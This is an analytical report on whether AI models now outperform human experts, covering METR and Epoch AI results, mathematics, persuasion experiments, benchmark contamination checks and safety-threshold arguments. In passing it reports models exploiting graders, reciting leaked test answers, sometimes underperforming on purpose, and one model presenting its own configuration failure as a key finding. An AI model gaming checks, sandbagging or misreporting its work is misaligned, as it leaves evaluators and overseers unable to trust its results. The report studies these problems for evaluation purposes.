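Models did much worse when the work called for judgment. In one task, they had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports only that none was good enough for METR to use, which is milder because a researcher can get a good idea from a design that won't work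 as it stands. Both also report that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar." The summary line above Faisal's article, that no model cleared the bar, is therefore too strong. METR's bar is probably lower than its standard for an evaluation it would actually run.

Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

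Models with weak judgment can still be very helpful. According to Newsroom America, METR suggested earlier in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A model could do that by quickly writing code for researchers who decide what to build, without being better than any of them at research as a whole.

### Discoveries in mathematics and security

The case is strongest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked the status of the top 100. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the recent rate is about 16 times as high.

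Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the idea that models get these results mainly by searching for counterexamples, which can be easier than finding a proof.

Counts of solved problems can overstate progress. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. From January 2024 through August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that people had solved some of them years earlier and the change only recorded a rediscovery. Such rediscoveries are less likely among the 100 most-mentioned problems, because so many people follow them, but mentions measure attention rather than difficulty. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) judged that mathematical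 discovery had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that doesn't measure the papers' value.

It is also hard to find out how often models fail. That summer OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A comment at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős was similar, at 3% within the standard budget and 7% with much larger budgets.

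Although the failure rate was above 90%, human mathematicians had solved none of the 68 conjectures. The comparison is biased in the models' favor, because a list of open problems leaves out every problem people have solved, including those that models can't solve. A model can therefore do better than people on such a list, but not worse.

First Proof's problems have the opposite bias, because mathematicians had already solved all of them. In the October round, the best system solved nine of the ten, and GPT-6 Astra working alone solved seven. So the best systems can solve most of the problems that specialists recently solved in their own research, as well as some that no specialist had solved. The ten problems come from such different fields that few mathematicians could solve seven of them, and certainly not in a day.

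Neither kind of test measures whether a model can build a theory that other mathematicians want to use.

The record in software security is more mixed. METR's August study found that most of the extra vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in two widely used programs, cURL and OpenSSL, were credited to AI. For Firefox, Microsoft's products and the large combined databases, AI-credited discoveries accounted for only a small share of the rise. Disclosures of more severe vulnerabilities had generally accelerated less, and the number known to have been exploited had grown much more slowly than the number discovered. Models are evidently finding real flaws that people had missed, but a count of flaws overstates the gain if the extra ones matter less.

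### Persuasion

The most careful comparison with human experts is in persuasion, where there are no correct answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a model or a person who argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

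The researchers went to some trouble to find good human persuaders and give them a reason to try. Beforehand they ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the top tenth or so. They also recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement compared with the control group:

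| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row includes only the models' results from that second experiment. Calculated the same way, the models' lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so the gap narrowed, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

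Even the best individuals seem to have done worse than the models did on average. Across the first two experiments, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with the models' average of 13.9.

Speed explains much of the models' advantage. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people's views changed than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

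The models' advantage over champions therefore came from fitting far more argument into the same 14 minutes, not from arguing better word for word. That still counts as outperforming people if we compare what each side can achieve in one conversation, since nobody who uses a model to campaign would slow it down. It doesn't show that the models understand more deeply what moves people.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The model's effect was clearly larger, but the ratio of slightly more than three is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

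When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They found no lasting effect on donations. They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that all the conversations were between strangers. The models they tested were older than today's best, so newer ones may well have a larger lead.

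### Ordinary professional work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marks each piece of work against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard when Hong tried them in November.

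The models often made mistakes of judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to work from, but it produced a cluttered graph, while the human designer made a clean, simple one. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding.

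These tests are closer to real employment than almost any benchmark, but the 65% may not be a good measure of how far models are behind people. The tests score models against a standard that employees don't always fully meet on their first attempt either. All the tasks come from a single research organization. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average will stay low even as models take over more of the work.

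Similarly, Fable 5 matched or beat freelancers on 15.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models now exceed professionals in general.

### Learning from practice, vision and trick questions

People also get better at a job by doing it. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, named after the card game Earthborne Rangers, tests learning over repeated games, and in July 2026 models did worse than people on it. This weakness could matter more at work than in an exam, because an employee learns a great deal in a year that nobody has written down. But December's leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, all came out after July, so the result is evidence about their predecessors.

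The best-known failures of vision are on analog clocks and Epoch AI's furniture parts, two tasks that ordinary adults find easy. These results also date from the first half of the year, so they are weak evidence that today's models still fail at them. On MMMU's college-level questions with images, models had almost caught up with the best human expert by early 2026.

Trick questions are a third traditional weakness. Adding irrelevant details to GSM8K problems lowered models' scores. But GSM8K dates from 2021, and models have since improved so much at mathematics that this result is weak evidence about current models.

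### Are the gaps closing?

The optimistic reading is that the remaining gaps between models and people are temporary. On METR's evaluation-design task, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year. The best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixfold since its release. When the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI in February, it failed every task, but by October making one kind of chart was largely automatic. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds for another year, time horizons will be about ten times as long.

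Each doubling might not represent the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how difficulty for AI depends on human working time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive but doesn't undermine the recent gains, since the leading models can already do tasks that take people well over 30 minutes.

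The more skeptical reading is that models have advanced rapidly where a program can check the answer and much less elsewhere. This is plausibly because developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is straightforward when a program can recognize success, as in coding and mathematics, but much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction.

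Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. The fourth measure, a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A program can check this work too, so being easy to check isn't enough by itself to make progress speed up. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of data on older models for this test and could have missed an acceleration.

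The AI companies' own records also support the skeptical reading. On November 18, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to compare the two settings at an 80% success rate. According to Faisal's account of the figures, models could reliably do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours.

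The contrast with METR's headline figure of 27 hours comes partly from the stricter success rate. With a typical curve, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting just under seven hours, which is still far longer than 16 minutes. But Naam gets the longer estimates by converting the models' scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons, which adds further uncertainty. Employees may also give vague instructions, or hand over harder work as the models improve, which would keep the internal figures low.

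At METR's doubling rate, a gap of 33 to 41 times equals a delay of 18 or 19 months. If real work consistently lagged behind the benchmarks by that much, the optimists would be largely right. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based estimates did. If that continues, the delay will get longer, though four months is a short period to judge by.

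Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into the skeptical account, because models beat champions at it even though no program can check whether an argument is good. But their advantage came from producing a lot of relevant text very quickly, which helps much less with deciding whether an experiment is worth running. The evidence best fits a mixture of the two readings. Models are improving at work that is hard to check, but more slowly, and nobody has enough such tasks to say when they will catch up.

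### Which kinds of "superhuman" the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that models are better than skilled specialists at particular kinds of work. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually, but not always, outperform the specialists METR tested. In text-based persuasion, models outperform debaters and canvassers only when the models can write at their own speed. On science exam questions, the best model in 2025 had already surpassed the experts who checked GPQA.

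Evidence supports the claim that models are better than the best people in two areas, persuasion and mathematics. None of the 275 human persuaders beat the models' average, although a politician or a star salesperson might. In mathematics, AI systems have solved problems that no one who tried had been able to solve, and they have done so much faster than any earlier generation of mathematicians. They are therefore superhuman at solving some hard problems, but not at every part of a mathematician's job.

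Current models are not better than specialists in every field. In November they did not meet the standard for Epoch AI's employees. They also matched freelancers on fewer than one project in six and were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. There is even less evidence that they meet the strongest definition of superhuman, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything.

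It is much easier to argue that models have a greater range than any one person. GPT-6 Astra solved most of First Proof's research problems without a harness and also compromised AISI's hardest network. Very few people could do either, and probably nobody could do both. But the same model also mistook an effect of its own badly set token budget for a discovery.

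## What evidence would tell a failed test from a superhuman model?

Suppose a new genetics exam comes out, and within a month a model scores 97% on it, compared with 70% for doctoral students. The model may know more genetics than the students, the exam may be badly made, or the developer may have trained the model on the answers. Any of these could explain the score, so evaluators need further checks whose results would differ depending on which is true.

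### Four explanations of a top score

- The test is faulty. It accepts wrong answers or gives away part of the solution, so even a weak model can score well.
- The model has memorized or exploited the test. It recalls the answers, or it satisfies the marking program without doing the work.
- The model has mastered a narrow skill. It can answer new questions of the same kind, but the ability doesn't extend much further.
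- The model is broadly better than experts. It would beat them on new questions and at most of the other work in their field, or in several fields.

Errors in the answer key aren't on this list, because they lower the noise ceiling instead of raising scores.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for seven checks:

| Check | Faulty test | Memorized or exploited | Narrow skill | Broadly better than experts |
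|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test of the same kind | Score falls if the new test lacks the fault | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Rewording and irrelevant details | Little change | Score falls | Score mostly holds | Score holds |
| Score trend around the test's release | No jump | Later models jump above the trend | Jump only if developers trained for such questions | No jump |
| Blind review of disputed answers | Experts find errors in the marking | Model repeats the key's errors | Experts often side with the model | Experts often side with the model |
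| Contest under equal conditions | People score high too | Model loses on new tasks | Model wins at this skill only | Model wins in most areas |
| Transfer to skills nobody trained for | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Experts write new questions | Models fail many | Models fail many | Models fail few in this format, many in others | Models fail few in any format |

These are tendencies, and a model can fit more than one column, for example if it memorized a tenth of the answers and worked out the rest. Models sometimes exploit the scoring or perform below their real ability, so evaluators must also check how a model got its score. The last two columns are nearly identical for the first four checks. Passing more new genetics exams doesn't show whether a model is good at anything besides genetics exams.

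### Newly written tests of the same kind

If a leaked answer key explains the 97%, the model should do worse on a second exam with new questions on the same syllabus. The second exam has to be equally hard, which the examiners can check by giving both exams to students who have seen neither. If the students average 70% on each and the model drops from 97% to 75%, about 22 points of its first score came from something other than knowing genetics.

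MaxxBench, from October 2026, is a real test of this type. Its makers took 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, changed the requirements or the starting code (for instance, by asking for lowercase filenames), and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) ran two models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

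They interpret the drop as a sign that developers had tuned the models to familiar benchmarks. That is plausible, but the changed tasks may simply be harder, because an extra requirement adds another way to fail. Having a group of engineers work on both versions could show how much harder they are. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved over two thirds of the changed tasks, and memorization can't explain most of that success. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote the original tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which limits what a model could have learned from those projects.

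A new version that is deliberately harder is less useful for this purpose. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. SWE-2's larger drop could mean that its developer had tuned it to the old version. It could also mean that SWE-2 is worse at large tasks, since the new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average and its grading is stricter. The new version separates the two models much better than the old one did, but it can't explain their old scores.

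### Rewording and irrelevant details

Evaluators can also keep the questions and change only how they present them. In the flower question, they could reorder the answer options, or mention that the plants grow beside a river and that 30% of them are over a meter tall. The answer would still be 42%. A model that understands the genetics should still find it, while one that has memorized the original question may not.

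*Static Benchmarks Are Broken* (Rossiello and Subramaniam, 2026) bases its case for dynamic evaluation on the drop in models' scores when MMLU and GSM8K questions are changed. The paper considers the remaining weaknesses of dynamic evaluation fixable, but the survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) found that existing dynamic benchmarks didn't fully meet its criteria for a good one.

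The check works only if the change doesn't affect the correct answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore keeps the original numbers and correct answer for every altered question, and checks each one for validity before using it. Even then, as *perturber* (2026) notes, typos and paraphrases preserve meaning in different senses. A typo rarely changes a question's meaning, but a paraphrase can make the question slightly easier or harder.

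Newer results are more mixed than the case for dynamic evaluation suggests. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports measurable falls in average accuracy on three reworked versions of GSM8K, with changes that included new numbers, rephrasings and irrelevant sentences about the same topic. The models tested included reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested fairly small, open-weight models on four-step deductions with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most still did well with 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no errors even with 128, although DeepSeek-R1 14B fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

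A model's score can fall on altered questions even if it hasn't memorized the originals, because irrelevant details can mislead a model that reads carelessly. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) added distracting content to images without changing the right answers. The original model kept 92.1% of its accuracy, while versions with extra training in reasoning kept only 84.4% to 90.3%. The extra training seems to have made the models easier to distract, which is a different weakness from having seen the test. A score that stays the same after rewording is clearer evidence, because it makes simple recall of the answers an unlikely explanation.

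### Signs that a model has seen the test

Contamination can show up in the scores themselves. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for it in AIME 2025, a math competition from February 2025. Models released before the competition can't have trained on its problems, but later ones can. For comparison they used MATH-500, an older set of competition problems that came out before any of the models did. They fitted this equation:

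logit(y) = α + β × logit(m) + γ × L

Here y is a model's score on AIME 2025 and m is its score on MATH-500. L is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones. The logit of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The numbers α and β describe the usual relationship between the two tests, and γ is the extra amount later models get on AIME.

Suppose α is −2 and β is 1. A model that scores 95% on MATH-500 has a logit of 2.94, so its expected logit on AIME is 0.94, or a score of 72%. If later models that score 95% on MATH-500 typically score 85% on AIME, which is a logit of 1.73, then γ is 1.73 − 0.94 = 0.79 and needs an explanation.

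For 90 models with MATH-500 scores in the range where the earlier and later groups overlap, the estimated shift, γ, was positive but not statistically significant. If there were no real shift, chance would still produce an estimate at least that large about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore found no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores, though they couldn't rule out modest contamination.

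The method can miss contamination or detect it where there is none. If newer models had also trained more heavily on MATH-500, both scores would rise and γ might stay near zero. One dishonest developer among many would hardly affect γ. Training models on entirely different competition math problems, however, could raise γ without any leak.

A more direct method is to see whether a model can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tried this with four base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and was allowed to keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers, and even copied a misspelling, "examble". It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 35% of the questions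 in GPQA's main set with their answers.

To measure the effect, the researchers counted every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted score understates ERNIE's ability, since the model could presumably have solved some of the recited problems anyway. On HumanEval, the adjustment cuts its score from 100% to under 4%. But a model that recites nothing may still be contaminated, because it may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the whole question.

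A third sign is that a model's output includes details it could only have learned from the test. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check but the task description omits. A trained musician might guess roughly those ranges, so this example isn't conclusive by itself. But during ordinary work, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor.

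OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes.

Evaluators can hide part of a multiple-choice question and ask a model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models were much less successful at this on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. But some options follow an obvious pattern, so one correct guess is weak evidence that the model has seen the question before.

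### Blind review of disputed answers

Suppose the model disagrees with the genetics answer key on 30 of 500 questions. The examiners can show specialists both answers to each of the 30, in random order, without revealing which came from the key. If the specialists prefer the model's answer on 24 of them, then on those 30 questions the key is wrong more often than the model. The examiners should also have the specialists check some questions where the model and the key agree, because a model that has memorized the key will repeat the key's mistakes, and a review of only the disagreements would miss them.

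The reviewers also need enough time. The original reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, in which FutureHouse found many errors, spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. After Zhai and colleagues repaired 1,143 of the exam's questions, eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points.

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified was much more thorough, though it examined whole tasks instead of comparing unlabeled answers. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of those tasks, the tests required specific code details and so rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one task described a single bug in a math program,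 but its tests covered three.

Correcting errors like these usually raises scores. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and hardly changed their order. The defects had made the agents look worse than they were, but weren't why some agents ranked above others.

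Tests that accept bad work, by contrast, raise scores, so they can explain a top score. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions, and the five leading agents lost an average of 14.6 points. Language models wrote the new tests, so some of them may reject good solutions. Specialists would have to review a sample of the rejected code to find out how often this happens.

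### Contests under equal conditions

In a contest, people and models do the same new tasks with the same time and tools, and judges mark the work without knowing who did it. If the tasks are too easy or the marking is too generous, people will score high as well. A contest therefore guards against faults that help both sides equally, including ones that other checks might miss.

Small contests rarely show whether a model is better than people. In the 2025 FrontierMath competition, o4-mini scored 22% and the average team scored 19%, but on 23 problems that is a difference of less than one problem. In a larger contest, a model and a specialist might each do 100 tasks, with judges choosing the better result each time. If the two were equally good, the model would win about 50 tasks, give or take 10, so it would have to win at least 60 for the judges to be 95% confident that it was better. That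 would still be evidence about only one specialist, so the organizers should spread the tasks among many.

The result can also depend on which conditions the organizers make equal. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models beat coached debaters when both had the same amount of time, but not when the models also had to write at human speed and length. The choice of task matters too, as METR's comparisons with skilled people showed.

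### What the test measures, and what carries over

Before asking whether a skill is narrow or broad, evaluators have to know which skill the test measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 16.0% used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so the figures may not describe the newest benchmarks.

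Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model can solve every problem and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so a perfect score doesn't show that it is good at arithmetic in general. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math, but they want more justification before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

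A benchmark's name can also be misleading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One measure from BBQ, a social bias test, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests. Among ability benchmarks, tests with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", often agreed as closely as tests with the same label.

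To find out how far a skill carries over, evaluators can give a model tasks that its developers are unlikely to have trained it for. RosettaBench's *Measuring learning, not memorisation* (2026) has models solve 150 programming contest problems in invented languages, with a new vocabulary for each problem. Only two of 16 models lost less than 15% of their performance. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, solved 70% of the problems in Python but only 0.7% of the main set in the invented languages, so its Python score was a poor guide to how well it could program in those languages. For 14 of the models, the typical mistake was to slip back into Python. Human programmers would also make mistakes in a language they had just met, so they would have to take the test too before anyone could say that the models are worse than humans at learning.

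Skills learned for one benchmark sometimes carry over to another. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, describes a model given extra training on practice tasks for one benchmark of professional work. It rose from 17th to 4th place on that benchmark and gained 5.7 points on another test of professional reasoning it hadn't trained for. The two tests cover neighboring skills, but simple memorization wouldn't have produced the second gain. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2, an old model, on nine test sets and tried it on a tenth. They conclude that a model can score well on tests it has seen without any meaningful general ability.

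The leading models still have uneven results. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but, according to Scale Labs, scores 53.6% on a test of intuitive visual reasoning, where the best model scores 55.4%. A near-perfect score in research mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee one on other tests. Without a human baseline for the visual test, though, we can't tell from these scores whether people are better at it.

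### Can experts still write questions that models fail?

The last check favors the experts. An organizer pays specialists well to write questions on topics they choose in their own fields, with a bonus for each fair question that the best models get wrong. A question is fair if another specialist in the field can answer it correctly without having seen the answer. This rule excludes ambiguous questions. It also excludes unsolved problems, which models can fail without being worse than people.

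Humanity's Last Exam offers a rough starting point, although its organizers didn't apply this rule. Its contributors asked about subjects as specialized as closed syllables in Biblical Hebrew (University of Sydney, 2026), and the models of the time answered about 19% of their submissions incorrectly. The share of submissions that were both fair and too hard for the models was lower, because many of the answer keys were wrong. Organizers could rerun the competition against today's best models, counting only fair questions, to see how much harder it has become to find a weakness.

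The relevant evidence is the share of all fair questions that models fail, not their score on the questions left after organizers remove those that models can answer. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of a set of 100 questions, and whether one gets a question right is independent of whether the other does. If the organizers keep only the 50 questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%, although they are equally good. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticize Humanity's Last Exam for this kind of bias. The same filter makes models look worse compared with people, because it removes questions that models can answer but keeps those that most experts can't.

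Suppose the specialists write 300 fair questions and the best model gets all of them right. If it would normally fail 1% or more of such questions, it would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The specialists couldn't find a weakness even though they chose the topics and knew the answers in advance, which is strong evidence that the model is better than they are at answering questions of this kind.

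If specialists can't write a question that a model gets wrong, that is evidence only about the kind of question they can submit. Each question must have a definite answer that a colleague can work out in a reasonable time, which rules out most of what specialists do at work. The same people might need only an afternoon to think of a project that the model would do badly. METR's staff easily found one when they asked models to design a new evaluation.

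### How much each check should change the odds

Evaluators can use Bayes' rule to combine these checks. They start with the odds that the test failed rather than that the model is superhuman, then multiply those odds by how many times more likely the new result is if the test failed than if the model is superhuman.

Suppose the evaluators think it equally likely that a model's top score comes from exploitation, which here includes memorized answers, or from real ability. The odds are 1 to 1. They write a new test of the same kind. If the model was exploiting the old test, they give it a probability of 0.2 of keeping its score, perhaps because the new test shares some of the same weaknesses. If the ability is real, the probability is 0.9. The model keeps its score, so the odds become

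(1/1) × (0.9/0.2) = 4.5

or 4.5 to 1 in favor of real ability, which is a probability of 82%. If the score had collapsed instead, the calculation would have used 0.1 and 0.8, and the odds would have been 8 to 1 in favor of exploitation.

It is tempting to run a second new test, multiply by 4.5 again, and announce odds of about 20 to 1. This is only correct if the second result is independent of the first under each explanation. If the same people write both tests in the same format, a trick that worked on the first will probably work on the second. Suppose a model that has already exploited one new test has a probability of 0.8 of getting through the next, and a model with real ability has a probability of 0.95. The second test then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.8, or 1.19:

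| Evidence | Odds for real ability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One new test | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Two similar tests, wrongly treated as independent | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Two similar tests, allowing for the overlap | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| One new test and a very different check | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

The last row assumes a further check that an exploiting model that has passed the new test would pass with probability 0.3, compared with 0.9 for a model with real ability. A blind review of the model's full solutions might differ enough from the new test to separate the two this well, but a second exam from the same writers probably would not.

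Benchmarks with different names also aren't necessarily independent. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that tests of "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not measure clearly different abilities. If they don't, passing both is little more evidence than passing one. The overlap could also mean that models have some general ability that helps with both, which would support the case for broad superiority. But the models in that study ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything. Scores on the two kinds of test could agree much less among the few models at the top.

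The same calculation shows why a new test can't separate a narrow skill from broad superiority. If a model would keep its score with a probability of 0.9 whether its skill is narrow or broad, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing the model on a different kind of work is more informative. Suppose a broadly superior model would match specialists at a randomly chosen new job with a probability of 0.8, and a narrow one with a probability of 0.2. If the odds start even, one failure makes a narrow skill four times as likely as broad superiority.

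## What can safety decisions rest on when no test sets an upper limit?

The checks in the previous section can take weeks or months, and a developer with a finished model may not want to wait that long. Developers have often justified releasing a model by showing that it fails certain tests. The best models now pass many of those tests, so developers and outside evaluators need other evidence.

### How a failed test becomes a safety argument

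Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company must add protections. In early 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A whole job is hard to turn into a test, so Anthropic tested parts of it. A model that can't do the parts can't do the job, so a model that failed the tests was below the threshold.

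A lower threshold covered software tasks that take two to eight hours. One test for it used 45 of the longer tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and a model had to solve more than half of them (22.5) on average. Claude Opus 4.6 fell just short with an average of 21.24, according to its system card, the document in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model.

That near miss isn't very reassuring, because broken tasks make a model look less capable, and therefore safer in a safety test. OpenAI's audit showed that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have flawed tests. Anthropic describes its 45 tasks as valid, but two faulty ones would be enough to explain the shortfall.

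Passing a test of this kind doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance drops to 0.7%. If it passes, the chance rises to 35%.

Suppose that models improve until even those without the dangerous ability pass 95% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance at 10%, where it started. The evaluators can no longer use the test to rule out the danger, but they have no new evidence that the danger is real. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark is invalid, but it weakens what people can infer from small differences in scores when comparing models.

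### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

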